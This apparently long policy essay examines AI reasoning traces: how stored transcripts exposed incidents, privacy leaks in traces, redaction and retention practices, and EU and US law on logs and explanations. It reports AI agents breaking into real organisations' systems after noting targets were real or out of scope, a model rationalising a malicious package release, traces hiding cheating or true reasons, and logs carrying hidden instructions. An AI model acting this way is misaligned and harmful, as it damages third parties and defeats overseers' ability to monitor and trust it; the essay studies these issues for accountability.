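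The investigators made a small check of this kind. Hugging Face says it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. Server logs are less independent once an attacker takes over the servers, as the agents did in parts of Hugging Face's network, so logs are safest on a separate system that only accepts new entries.

None of this makes a trace more faithful. In the loan case, the employer's system could confirm that the agent fetched the reference, and a fingerprint could prove that nobody edited the trace, but the agent's stated reasons would still omit the hospital remark.

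### Anthropic's search of its stored transcripts

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open.

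This is a strong example of the benefit of keeping transcripts. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. Only about one run in 23,500 was bad, so a reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also have flagged about 141 other runs by mistake, which is manageable in a single search.

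The traces show that the models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but carried on, twice because it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was 2026, and published the package, which ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

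Without the traces, Anthropic would have known that one model stopped and the others didn't, but not how any of them had interpreted its situation. Even with the traces, it is hard to tell an honest mistake from a rationalization. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its later report was harsher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and cited recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Repeating the tests with a prompt that correctly described the internet connection would distinguish between these explanations better than rereading the same traces.

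The misleading prompt may not explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first search also missed a separate batch of transcripts. These recorded a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic came across the batch in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR.

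## What a stored reasoning log can leak, and ways to limit it

In late July, Anthropic could still find a break-in from April because it had kept the transcripts. Such transcripts also preserve everything else the models wrote while they worked. In commercial use, this can include customers' names, passwords, medical details and discarded suspicions about people.

### Why a trace holds more than the answer

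A model uses its trace as working memory, so it copies in facts that it needs but may leave out of the answer it writes for a reader. The loan agent's trace gives the applicant's income and debt payments, while its message to her contains neither figure. A trace can also contain ideas that the model rejects. If the agent had considered whether the applicant had forged a payslip and then found nothing wrong, the log would still contain the suspicion, even though the message wouldn't mention it.

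In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often models write out private details. They invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, such as age and health conditions, and put them in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a doctor's appointment. This gave 4,160 questions about whether an assistant should share a particular detail. They instructed the models to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning.

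The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow this instruction. Depending on the model, 19–78% of traces contained at least one real detail, and for six of the eight the share was about half. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders most often, but in only 5% of its traces.

The researchers classified about three-quarters of the leaks they examined as plain recollection, as when a model asked about a user's age writes the age down. Each test question is about one particular detail, which makes such leaks more likely. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how often an agent writes out irrelevant details during a long task.

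Longer reasoning made the answers more private but the traces less so. When three models had to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the privacy score of their answers rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces with private details rose by about 12. A company that checked only the answers would have thought that privacy had improved. The models also continued their reasoning in the answer 5.55% of the time on average, and one model did so 26.4% of the time.

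### Newer measurements

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, put invented personal details into prompts, told six models not to repeat them and then asked for them. The models disclosed the details in 52.3% of tests when the researchers asked directly, and in 86.3% when they also requested step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.3's disclosure rate for email addresses rose from 1% to 100%. But the researchers designed these prompts to draw the details out, and the models wrote their reasoning on request, so the figures don't show what a hidden trace contains in ordinary use.

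*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) compares traces with answers more directly, using confidential records about other people. In all four model families with a reasoning mode, some replies repeated the records in the trace but not in the answer. This happened in 3–49% of complete replies, depending on the model. Reasoning reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but the model exposed records in either the trace or the answer in 65% of its replies. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, yet exposed them in half of its replies. The larger Gemma 4 model did so in only 3%.

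Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. The instruction might work better on newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can control their traces more reliably.

Private data can also spread through the messages agents send each other, which become part of the transcript. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that models that completed more of their task also tended to leak more. Reasoning versions of Qwen generally leaked more than the ordinary versions, though results for the 4-billion-parameter pair suggest that reasoning alone doesn't determine how much a model leaks.

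### Private data in published agent sessions

Developers sometimes publish agent sessions so that others can repeat their work. These sessions may include encrypted reasoning blocks, which the developers can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public sessions for *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks. They then used AI models to look for private material.

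Personal data or credentials appeared in 1,028 reasoning blocks (0.3%) and 328 sessions (4.9%). The share of sessions is higher because each session contained 47 blocks on average, and it counted if even one block included such data. The blocks contained 367 distinct items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that let software use an online service. In one trace, the model had listed a hair salon's clients with their treatments and prices.

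The researchers' own summary of *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* also gives a total of 704 items, 64 of which appear nowhere in the visible history. This total leaves out benchmark runs, in which agents often act for an invented person with a full set of personal details. But it includes technical details, 279 of which are file or repository paths. The paper's detailed counts show how the figures fit together:

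| Type of item | All sessions | Without benchmark runs | Of these, only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical details | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

Outside the benchmarks, the researchers found 330 items of personal data and credentials, 29 of which were only in the hidden reasoning. A careful developer could have removed the other 301 from the visible text, but copies would have remained in the encrypted blocks.

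Anonymising a session could create new copies of the sensitive data. When users asked an agent to do this, the model often listed the sensitive values in its hidden reasoning so that it could remove them. Other sensitive items may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations.

The counts are approximate. A first AI reviewer flagged 27,165 blocks, but the paper reports a second check on only 6,950 of them, so the totals may be too low. They may also be too high, because the second reviewer had instructions to count doubtful items as real. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more sensitive data than published ones. This is plausible, since people are less likely to publish sessions they know are sensitive, but the researchers didn't test it.

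The providers have since fixed the flaw. Matthew Green had reported a related weakness to OpenAI and Anthropic months earlier, but according to Cryptography Engineering, OpenAI said his report could not be reproduced and Anthropic saw no security implications. The companies acted quickly only after Panfilov and colleagues showed that the hidden text could be recovered on a large scale.

Even with the fix, customers can't redact text they can't read. A lender could remove an applicant's details from every visible line of a log and still pass them on in an encrypted block. The only remedy is to delete the block before sharing the log. The researchers advise anyone who has already shared such blocks to treat the sensitive information in them as exposed. Some of that information, such as a loan applicant's medical history, can't be replaced the way a leaked password can.

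### Harmful instructions, trade secrets and theft

In one of Panfilov and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.8 told carmakers how to make cars harder to steal, but its hidden reasoning described how thieves steal them. A safety filter that checks only the answer would leave that description in the stored log. The researchers also showed that a shared log can carry hidden instructions that an agent may follow if someone resumes the session.

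Stored logs can also leak business secrets. *RedAct* (2026) lists formulas, thresholds, choices of tools and checking routines among the things an agent's trace can reveal. The loan agent might write down the lender's limits of 36% and 45% every time it assesses an application. One such trace reveals little, but thousands could show a competitor how the lender decides. AI companies worry about distillation for the same reason.

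Ahrend and colleagues include people who later gain access to stored traces among the attackers a company should consider. A thief could read years of traces at once and use any working credentials they contain to enter other systems. The damage depends heavily on how long the company keeps its logs. A lender that processes 1,000 applications a day holds about 30,000 traces if it deletes them after 30 days, and about 2.2 million if it keeps them for six years.

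### Redacting before, during or after the run

The lender could replace the applicant's name and account number with codes before the agent starts. The agent would never receive the originals, so it couldn't write them in its trace. *PAAC* (2026) tested whether removing private data changes how an agent works by comparing the tools it used and the number of steps it took. With minimal removal, the differences were no larger than those between repeated runs on unchanged data.

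This should work well for names and account numbers, which the agent doesn't need to judge an application, but it won't work for income. Removing the hospital remark from the employer's reference before the agent read it could have prevented the unfair refusal, but the lender would have had to foresee that references can contain such remarks.

Redacting the reasoning during the run is riskier. Green and colleagues let models finish reasoning, replaced the private details with placeholders, and then had the models answer. On average, usefulness scores fell by 8.13 points, while privacy scores rose by only 3.13. This method also makes an investigation harder, because the model answers from an edited version of its reasoning. The company would have to keep both versions to show what happened.

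Redacting the stored copy afterwards can't affect the decision, but the software still has to find the private details. Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of filter: fixed patterns, a simple word-based classifier, a small model that finds names and similar items, and a general language model. None was best across all models and prompts. At first, the language model tended to write long replies that could have leaked the details again, so the researchers restricted what it could write.

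One of their measures counts errors on dangerous details more heavily:

weighted score = sum of (weight × F1) ÷ sum of weights

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a filter catches most private details and raises few false alarms. The weighted score averages a filter's F1 across types of detail, with a weight of 1 for names, 3 for phone numbers and 9 for payment card numbers. A filter that scores 1.0 on names and 0.5 on card numbers has a simple average of 0.75 but a weighted score of (1 × 1.0 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.55.

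A filter that catches 95% of private details would still leave many logs unsafe. If each log contains five private details and the filter's misses are independent, about 23% of logs will contain at least one that it missed. A filter that searches for the original words would also miss translated details, and *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM* found that models sometimes repeated German, French or Italian records in English.

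*RedactionBench* (2026) reports that none of the 30 most downloaded Hugging Face models for finding personal data comes from peer-reviewed work. A lender should therefore test a filter on its own logs before relying on it.

*RedactionBench* also points out that the same information can be harmless in one setting and private in another. The phrase "often away for hospital appointments" contains no name or number, so a simple filter would leave it in. A better filter would flag it as health information and delete the only line that could explain the refusal.

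With a descriptive placeholder, such as "remark about health removed", an auditor could still see that the agent received health information just before it declined the application. But the lender couldn't rerun the application properly without the exact words, so it would need to keep the original somewhere safer. *RedAct* takes a similar approach to trade secrets. It replaces reusable details with more general descriptions and is meant to keep the evidence an audit needs. Writing "within the range left to judgment" would hide the lender's limits, but an auditor would need the actual figures to check the decision.

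### Sharing less and restricting access

A company can keep all the reasoning from a recipient, including any encrypted blocks, by deleting the traces from the copy it shares. If it keeps the original, its own investigators still have the full log, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of what the traces contained.

Storing only summaries of the reasoning reduces what a log can leak. *Federation over Text* (2026) tested agents that shared abstracted versions of their reasoning without the original problems. An attacker model tried to reconstruct the agents' inputs from these versions, but its F1 score for matching the original words stayed below 0.25, and no personal data leaked. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one system and one kind of attack, and the paper offers no formal guarantee of privacy.

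A summary that is safe to share may omit details needed to investigate a decision. The summary "Confirmed income and compared it with existing debt" reveals almost nothing about the loan applicant, but it also leaves out the figures needed to check the calculation. If the agent had written in its trace that it was declining her because of the hospital remark, the summary might have left that out too.

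Restricting access keeps the full record but reduces the number of people who can read it. The lender could keep its logs on a separate system, require two people to approve each request, and record who opened which file and why. This protects applicants from curious staff, but not from a thief who breaks into the system. Investigators also need the company to give them access, as the outside team at OpenAI did.

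### How long OpenAI and Anthropic keep the text

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *your data*, a guide for business customers, says that by default the company keeps abuse-detection logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. OpenAI's main service for developers also stores responses for at least 30 days by default, and some of its other services keep conversations until the customer deletes them.

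In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, misuse and services where the customer controls storage. According to its *API and data retention*, the company doesn't keep conversation content by default, except with certain models. Customers should still plan for possible 30-day retention.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
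|---|---|---|
| Standard period | Up to 30 days for abuse logs; at least 30 days for stored responses | Deletion within 30 days |
| Zero retention | By approval | By approval |
| Main exceptions to zero retention | Suspected child-abuse images; models or customers that OpenAI excludes for safety reasons | Legal duties and misuse; results of safety checks |
| Rules for the most capable models | OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers | 30 days for Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, with some exceptions |
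| Safety data in the customer's own storage | Available to approved customers | Available to eligible customers |

Under zero retention, the AI company normally doesn't store prompts or responses after it has replied. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety checks, which could show that a system flagged something but not necessarily what the model wrote. The only copy of a trace may be in an encrypted block that the customer has but can't read.

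OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer in two ways. It can store encrypted logs that no person may review unless the law requires it. It can also let staff read content that automatic checks have flagged, but it reserves this option for investigating or preventing severe risks. Staff review gives the customer less privacy but makes it easier to find out whether an alarm was real.

Some logs last much longer. Anthropic offers organisations a system that records their staff's work with Claude, including sessions in its coding agent. It stores transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines for six years by default, unless the organisation sets a shorter period or zero retention applies. A company that has read only the 30-day rule could easily overlook these transcripts.

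Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version also need to check the cloud provider's terms. They should ask each company to confirm in writing how long it keeps raw traces, because general promises about prompts and responses may not make this clear.

### What deletion would cost in the loan case

Short retention limits what a thief can take, but it can also mean evidence is deleted before investigators look for it. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted the April transcripts before its July search, and the record of the January break-in before finding it in August. These records came from security tests rather than customers' conversations, so keeping them posed less risk to the public. A lender has to weigh the value of such evidence against the privacy of every applicant.

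| Safeguard | What it protects | What an investigator loses | Effect in the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacting the stored copy | Details the filter recognises | Those details and their exact wording | The hospital remark may disappear |
| Dropping traces before sharing | All reasoning, from the recipient | The recipient can't check the trace | An outside auditor has only the action record and messages |
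| Keeping only summaries | Most private details and rejected ideas | Exact wording and anything the summary missed | The debt calculation disappears |
| Restricting access | Logs, from people without permission | Nothing, if the company grants access | The full record survives |
| Short retention | Everything older than the limit | All evidence for later complaints | The trace may be gone after two months |
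| No retention | Everything on that company's systems | That company's copy, from the start | Only the lender's records remain |

If the applicant complains after two months, the AI company will have deleted its copy of the trace, but the lender can still check the debt calculation from its own records. If it kept the employer's reference, it can also rerun the application with and without the hospital remark. Losing the trace matters little here because the trace never mentioned the remark.

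But the lender couldn't have known that when the AI company deleted the trace. With another applicant, the agent might have written that it was declining the loan because of illness, and the trace would be the best evidence of discrimination. The lender should therefore ask the AI company to preserve the trace as soon as someone complains or a monitor raises an alarm. This works only if the trace still exists and the contract requires the company to keep it.

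The action record is more important here. It is also more sensitive because it contains the remark about the applicant's health. I would keep the original in a restricted store for as long as someone could reasonably challenge the decision, subject to the legal limits covered in the next section. Ordinary staff could use a copy with a placeholder in place of the remark. The lender should also remove encrypted blocks from anything it shares, and keep them after the conversation ends only if the AI company has agreed to read them in a dispute.

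## What the law requires to be recorded, deleted and disclosed

A lender needs a legal basis to keep the employer's reference for as long as someone could challenge the refusal. The European Union's AI Act will soon provide one by requiring companies to keep certain logs for a minimum period. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what the lender may keep and gives the applicant a right to see it. In a lawsuit, a judge can forbid a company to delete records or order it to hand them over. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before reasoning models existed, so applying them to a trace takes some interpretation.

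### The logs that the AI Act requires

The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Euronews (2025) lists analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses, so the loan agent would almost certainly qualify as one.

*Article 12*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help people notice when the system may be creating a risk or has changed substantially, follow its performance after release, and monitor it in everyday use.

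Under the Act, both providers and deployers must keep the logs. A provider develops a system and releases it or puts it to use under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. *Article 19*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and apply unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other institutions that follow EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

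A lender that handles 1,000 applications a day would hold about 180,000 logged runs at any time, six times as many as under a 30-day limit.

### Whether a reasoning trace is a log

None of these articles mentions reasoning. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result, but they don't have to include reasons.

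*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly reports that companies usually log inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, which is roughly the action record. It argues that these logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from people who don't really exercise oversight. It proposes a better record of how people and AI worked together, which could still leave out the model's reasoning.

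The more natural reading of Article 12 is that a company can comply by keeping a good record of actions and doesn't have to store traces. The article refers to events, and a sentence about a decision is not obviously an event separate from the decision itself. One can argue that the article covers traces too, because if an agent writes that it is declining someone because of illness, that line helps to identify a risk, which is one of the purposes of the log. If a company's system automatically stores readable traces, they look very much like logs, and the company would be unwise to delete them within six months. The Commission has to write guidelines on Articles 12 and 26, which could settle whether traces are covered.

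The lender also has a more practical problem: the AI company holds the readable trace and normally deletes it within 30 days, while the lender has at most an encrypted block. Article 19 doesn't bind the AI company unless it is the provider of the loan system. If it sold a general agent and the lender then used that agent to judge loans, the lender would become the provider. The six-month rule may therefore not apply to the readable trace.

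A contract could close this gap. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires a provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Breaking this duty can lead to a fine. The lender could use the agreement to ask for traces, though the supplier might answer that Article 12 doesn't require them. The original seller of a general agent must also help a customer that turns it into a high-risk system, unless the seller has clearly ruled out such a change.

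### When the duties begin

The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the amendment's most consequential change, and warns companies that the duties remain the same and take considerable time to prepare for.

| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
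|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems released before the relevant date | Only once their design changes significantly |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private lender that introduces its agent in 2026 might never have to comply if it never significantly changes the agent's design. That seems unlikely, since AI companies replace their models often, but the Act doesn't settle whether replacing an agent's underlying model counts as a significant design change.

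The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to retain all data and documents needed to check compliance, which could cover traces more directly. This power applies to companies that have built an AI system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI has with ChatGPT, and they can be fined if they disobey. It wouldn't apply to the lender, which built its system on someone else's model.

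### The limits that data protection law sets

The GDPR's data minimisation rule lets a company process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation rule forbids keeping identifiable personal data for longer than that purpose requires, but doesn't set a specific time limit.

These rules still allow the lender to keep logs for the AI Act's six-month minimum, because a legal duty to keep a log is a valid reason for keeping the personal data in it. But the lender would have to justify what it puts in the log. If a trace repeated an applicant's whole medical history when the decision needed only her income, the lender would struggle to defend storing the medical history.

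The applicant can also ask for a copy of her personal data, and the lender normally has a month to answer. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. The same probably applies to a model's comments about a loan applicant, so her copy could include a suspicion that the agent raised and then dropped, such as that she had forged a payslip.

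Leaving the trace with the AI company doesn't necessarily avoid this, because a company that processes data on a customer's behalf has to help the customer answer such requests. If the AI company has already deleted the trace, there is nothing to copy. The applicant can also ask the lender to erase her data, but the lender may refuse while it needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep it.

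Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

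The rules are stricter for health data. A lender can base a fully automated decision on it only with the applicant's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The employer's remark about hospital appointments probably qualifies as health data. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a web page contained health data because it said a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. If the remark changed the decision and the applicant hadn't consented, the refusal was probably unlawful, whatever the trace contains.

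Rerunning the application with and without the remark would show whether it mattered, but each rerun processes the health data again. The July amendment lets companies that provide or deploy any AI system use sensitive data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. It keeps the Act's existing safeguards for high-risk systems, including a ban on passing the data to other parties, which complicates testing for a lender that has to use a rented model. It would be safer to test invented applicants with similar finances first.

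British law has diverged a little. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more decisions without human involvement but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data, so a British lender would have much the same difficulty with the hospital remark.

### Whether a trace would explain the refusal

Someone subject to a fully automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated check rated the customer's credit as too poor. The customer wanted to know how the check had reached that result.

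The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A raw trace meets this standard poorly. Traces often run to many pages, so sending one would resemble the step-by-step description the court rejected. The lender could shorten it, but that wouldn't make it reliable evidence of the principles the agent actually applied. In the loan study by Arcuschin and colleagues, most responses didn't cite religion even when it had changed the decision.

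The lender has several things it could send the applicant:

| Possible explanation | Is it easy to follow? | Does it reveal the effect of the hospital remark? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Yes here, but often not | No |
| Reasoning summary | Yes | No |
| Original refusal message | Yes | No |
| Results of reruns with and without the remark | Yes, if the lender describes them plainly | Yes |

Suppose the agent declined the application in 18 of 20 test runs with the remark and 7 of 20 without it. The lender could write that her debts take 41% of her income, that its policy leaves such cases to judgment, and that removing one remark about hospital appointments cut the refusal rate in its tests from 90% to 35%. This is close to the kind of explanation the court suggested, and it doesn't depend on the trace being faithful. However, the lender would also be admitting that it used health data in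 a way the GDPR probably forbids.

The court didn't discuss language models, and nobody knows how hard a judge would expect a lender to look for an influence missing from the trace. A lender that sent the trace in good faith might argue that it had passed on the best account available. That argument would be weak if the employer's remark was in the lender's own action record, since comparing two sets of runs is neither difficult nor expensive.

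Trade secrets don't automatically excuse the lender or its supplier from giving an explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal protected information, it must show that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. An AI company could therefore have to show a judge a trace that it hides from competitors.

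From December 2027, Article 86 of the AI Act should add a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a high-risk decision and the main elements of that decision. This right covers some decisions that people make with AI's help, which Article 22 may not cover. American credit rules also require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and the official commentary requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. If a trace gives debt as the reason for a refusal that was actually based on illness, a lender who relies on it could unknowingly break the law in the EU or the US.

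### Court orders to keep and hand over chat records

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial, through a process called discovery, as long as the burden is proportionate. Its best-known use against an AI company was in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get round their paywalls would delete the evidence. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, and those of many business customers using OpenAI's developer service. It didn't affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI stored no logs for them. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but District Judge Sidney Stein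 upheld the order in June.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to preserve what it had already saved and keep saving conversations from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that identified users. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that almost all of the sample was unrelated to the case. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but found that removing identifying details and limiting who could read the sample protected it sufficiently.

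In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in a New York criminal case that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence were not protected by lawyer–client privilege. The other side in a legal dispute may therefore be able to use what a person wrote to a chatbot about it as evidence.

None of these orders dealt specifically with reasoning traces, and no court appears to have decided whether a company must hand over raw traces or how much weight they deserve as evidence. But companies must usually hand over relevant records in their possession or control, and a stored trace could easily qualify. A lender that holds a trace only as an encrypted block would possess the record but couldn't read it, so the other side would probably have to demand the text from the AI company.

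Judges would then have to decide whether to trust the trace. In 2025, a committee of the American federal courts put out for comment a draft rule that would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. Under such a rule, the experiments on faithfulness would support using a trace to show what a model wrote before it acted, but would give much less support to a claim that the trace contains all of the model's reasons.

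### The risks of having a record and of having none

A company has understandable reasons to avoid storing traces. If one of the Hugging Face attackers' traces came up in court, a jury would remember that the agent acknowledged the attack was out of scope and then continued. A trace can contain suspicions that the model rejected, and a hostile lawyer could quote them without the rejection. Some admissions may be false, since models told to look for hints often report hints that aren't there. The company would also have to pay people to search the logs, and might expose private data or trade secrets in the process.

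American law generally allows a company to delete records on a routine schedule until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. After that, it must take reasonable steps to keep the relevant ones. If it fails to do so and the loss hurts the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the lost record was unfavourable to the company. A lender that lets a trace expire after the applicant's lawyer has written to the lender is in a much worse position than one that never stored it.

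Whether or not there is a dispute, American lenders must generally keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer's application for at least 25 months after telling the applicant the result. The employer's reference clearly falls under this rule. A readable trace that the lender holds might too, because the agent used the text as input when it wrote its decision.

Having no trace can also hurt a company that did nothing wrong. If the agent had considered the hospital remark and explicitly set it aside, the trace would be useful evidence for the defence, though not proof. Without it, the lender would have to rely on rerunning the model, which the AI company might have withdrawn.

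European law is starting to make missing evidence a greater legal risk in some cases. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so it wouldn't help someone who was refused a loan. A separate AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in a wider range of cases, but AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn it.

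The safest policy for the lender is to set a retention period in advance, follow it consistently, and suspend deletion as soon as someone complains. Avoiding traces altogether would keep some damaging sentences out of its files, but the applicant could still bring a claim based on the employer's reference and the refusal.

### Accountability when nobody can read the reasoning

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise. They open with the incidents of 2026, which include the attack on Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May, a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department, and a break-out in which Google's Gemini hacked several companies.

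Lawyers have reason to worry about losing traces, because courts often treat the same act differently depending on what the person knew and intended. Investigators found evidence of knowledge and intent in the Hugging Face traces. With an agent that writes almost nothing before it acts, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes does, they would have had to infer knowledge and intent from the actions and the message board.

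An AI agent's stated intention doesn't make its developer guilty. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that American and English courts can convict a company of a crime of this kind only if a human being had a guilty mind, and an AI system is neither an employee nor a senior manager. But traces can show what the developer's staff could have known. If a monitor had flagged hundreds of traces about an attack and staff had ignored them, those alarms would be strong evidence of negligence.

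Another objection is that the law could hold companies responsible without examining an agent's reasons. If a developer had to pay for any break-in by its agents, Hugging Face would only need to show what the agents did and what it cost. Current law doesn't go that far. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds important gaps, especially in the liability of model developers.

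Strict liability of this kind would work well for a break-in, which is wrong regardless of the agent's reasoning. It would work less well for the loan, because the lender's policy allows a refusal at 41%, and only the reason for that refusal makes it wrongful. Courts would still need a way to find that reason, though reruns might be better evidence of it than a trace.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer another way to assign blame, using a legal fiction that lets courts trace culpability through an AI system's observable characteristics without treating the system as a legal person. Accountability would then depend less on reasoning traces, but they would still be relevant because what an agent wrote before it acted is among the things an investigator can observe.

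If the law required readable reasoning, a developer could comply by training its model to write clear, respectable traces. The Baker experiment showed that training pressure on traces can remove admissions of cheating while the cheating continues. A legal requirement should therefore cover how often monitors catch known misconduct, as well as whether people can read the text.

O'Keefe and Winter's concern matters most when the reason for an act is important and nobody can test the system again. METR's investigators faced this after OpenAI deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face attack. For an ordinary loan decision, good action records and continued access to the same model would do more for accountability than a reasoning trace.

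Winter and O'Keefe had already argued for a more preventive approach. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposed designing agents to obey human laws, because capable agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Anyone checking whether an agent is disposed to obey the law would still need evidence of why it obeyed, since an agent that refrains from a crime only because it expects to be caught may commit it when it isn't monitored.

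### What developers must report about traces

American states have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could therefore report an attack on time even if it had deleted the traces that explain it.

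The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulating traces. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on the risks of each such model. The report should include information about what affects how well safeguards work, and the code's example is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read.

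In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki of OpenAI, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the code turns this request into a filing with a regulator. Astra's shorter and emptier traces are the kind of change the code expects a developer to report.

The code also says signatories should give independent evaluators access to any chains of thought a model produces. This would partly address the complaint of outside researchers who have had to work from summaries. After a serious incident, signatories should keep the relevant documentation for at least five years, far longer than the AI Act's minimum for ordinary logs. This preserves the chains of thought only if they still exist when the company recognises the incident.

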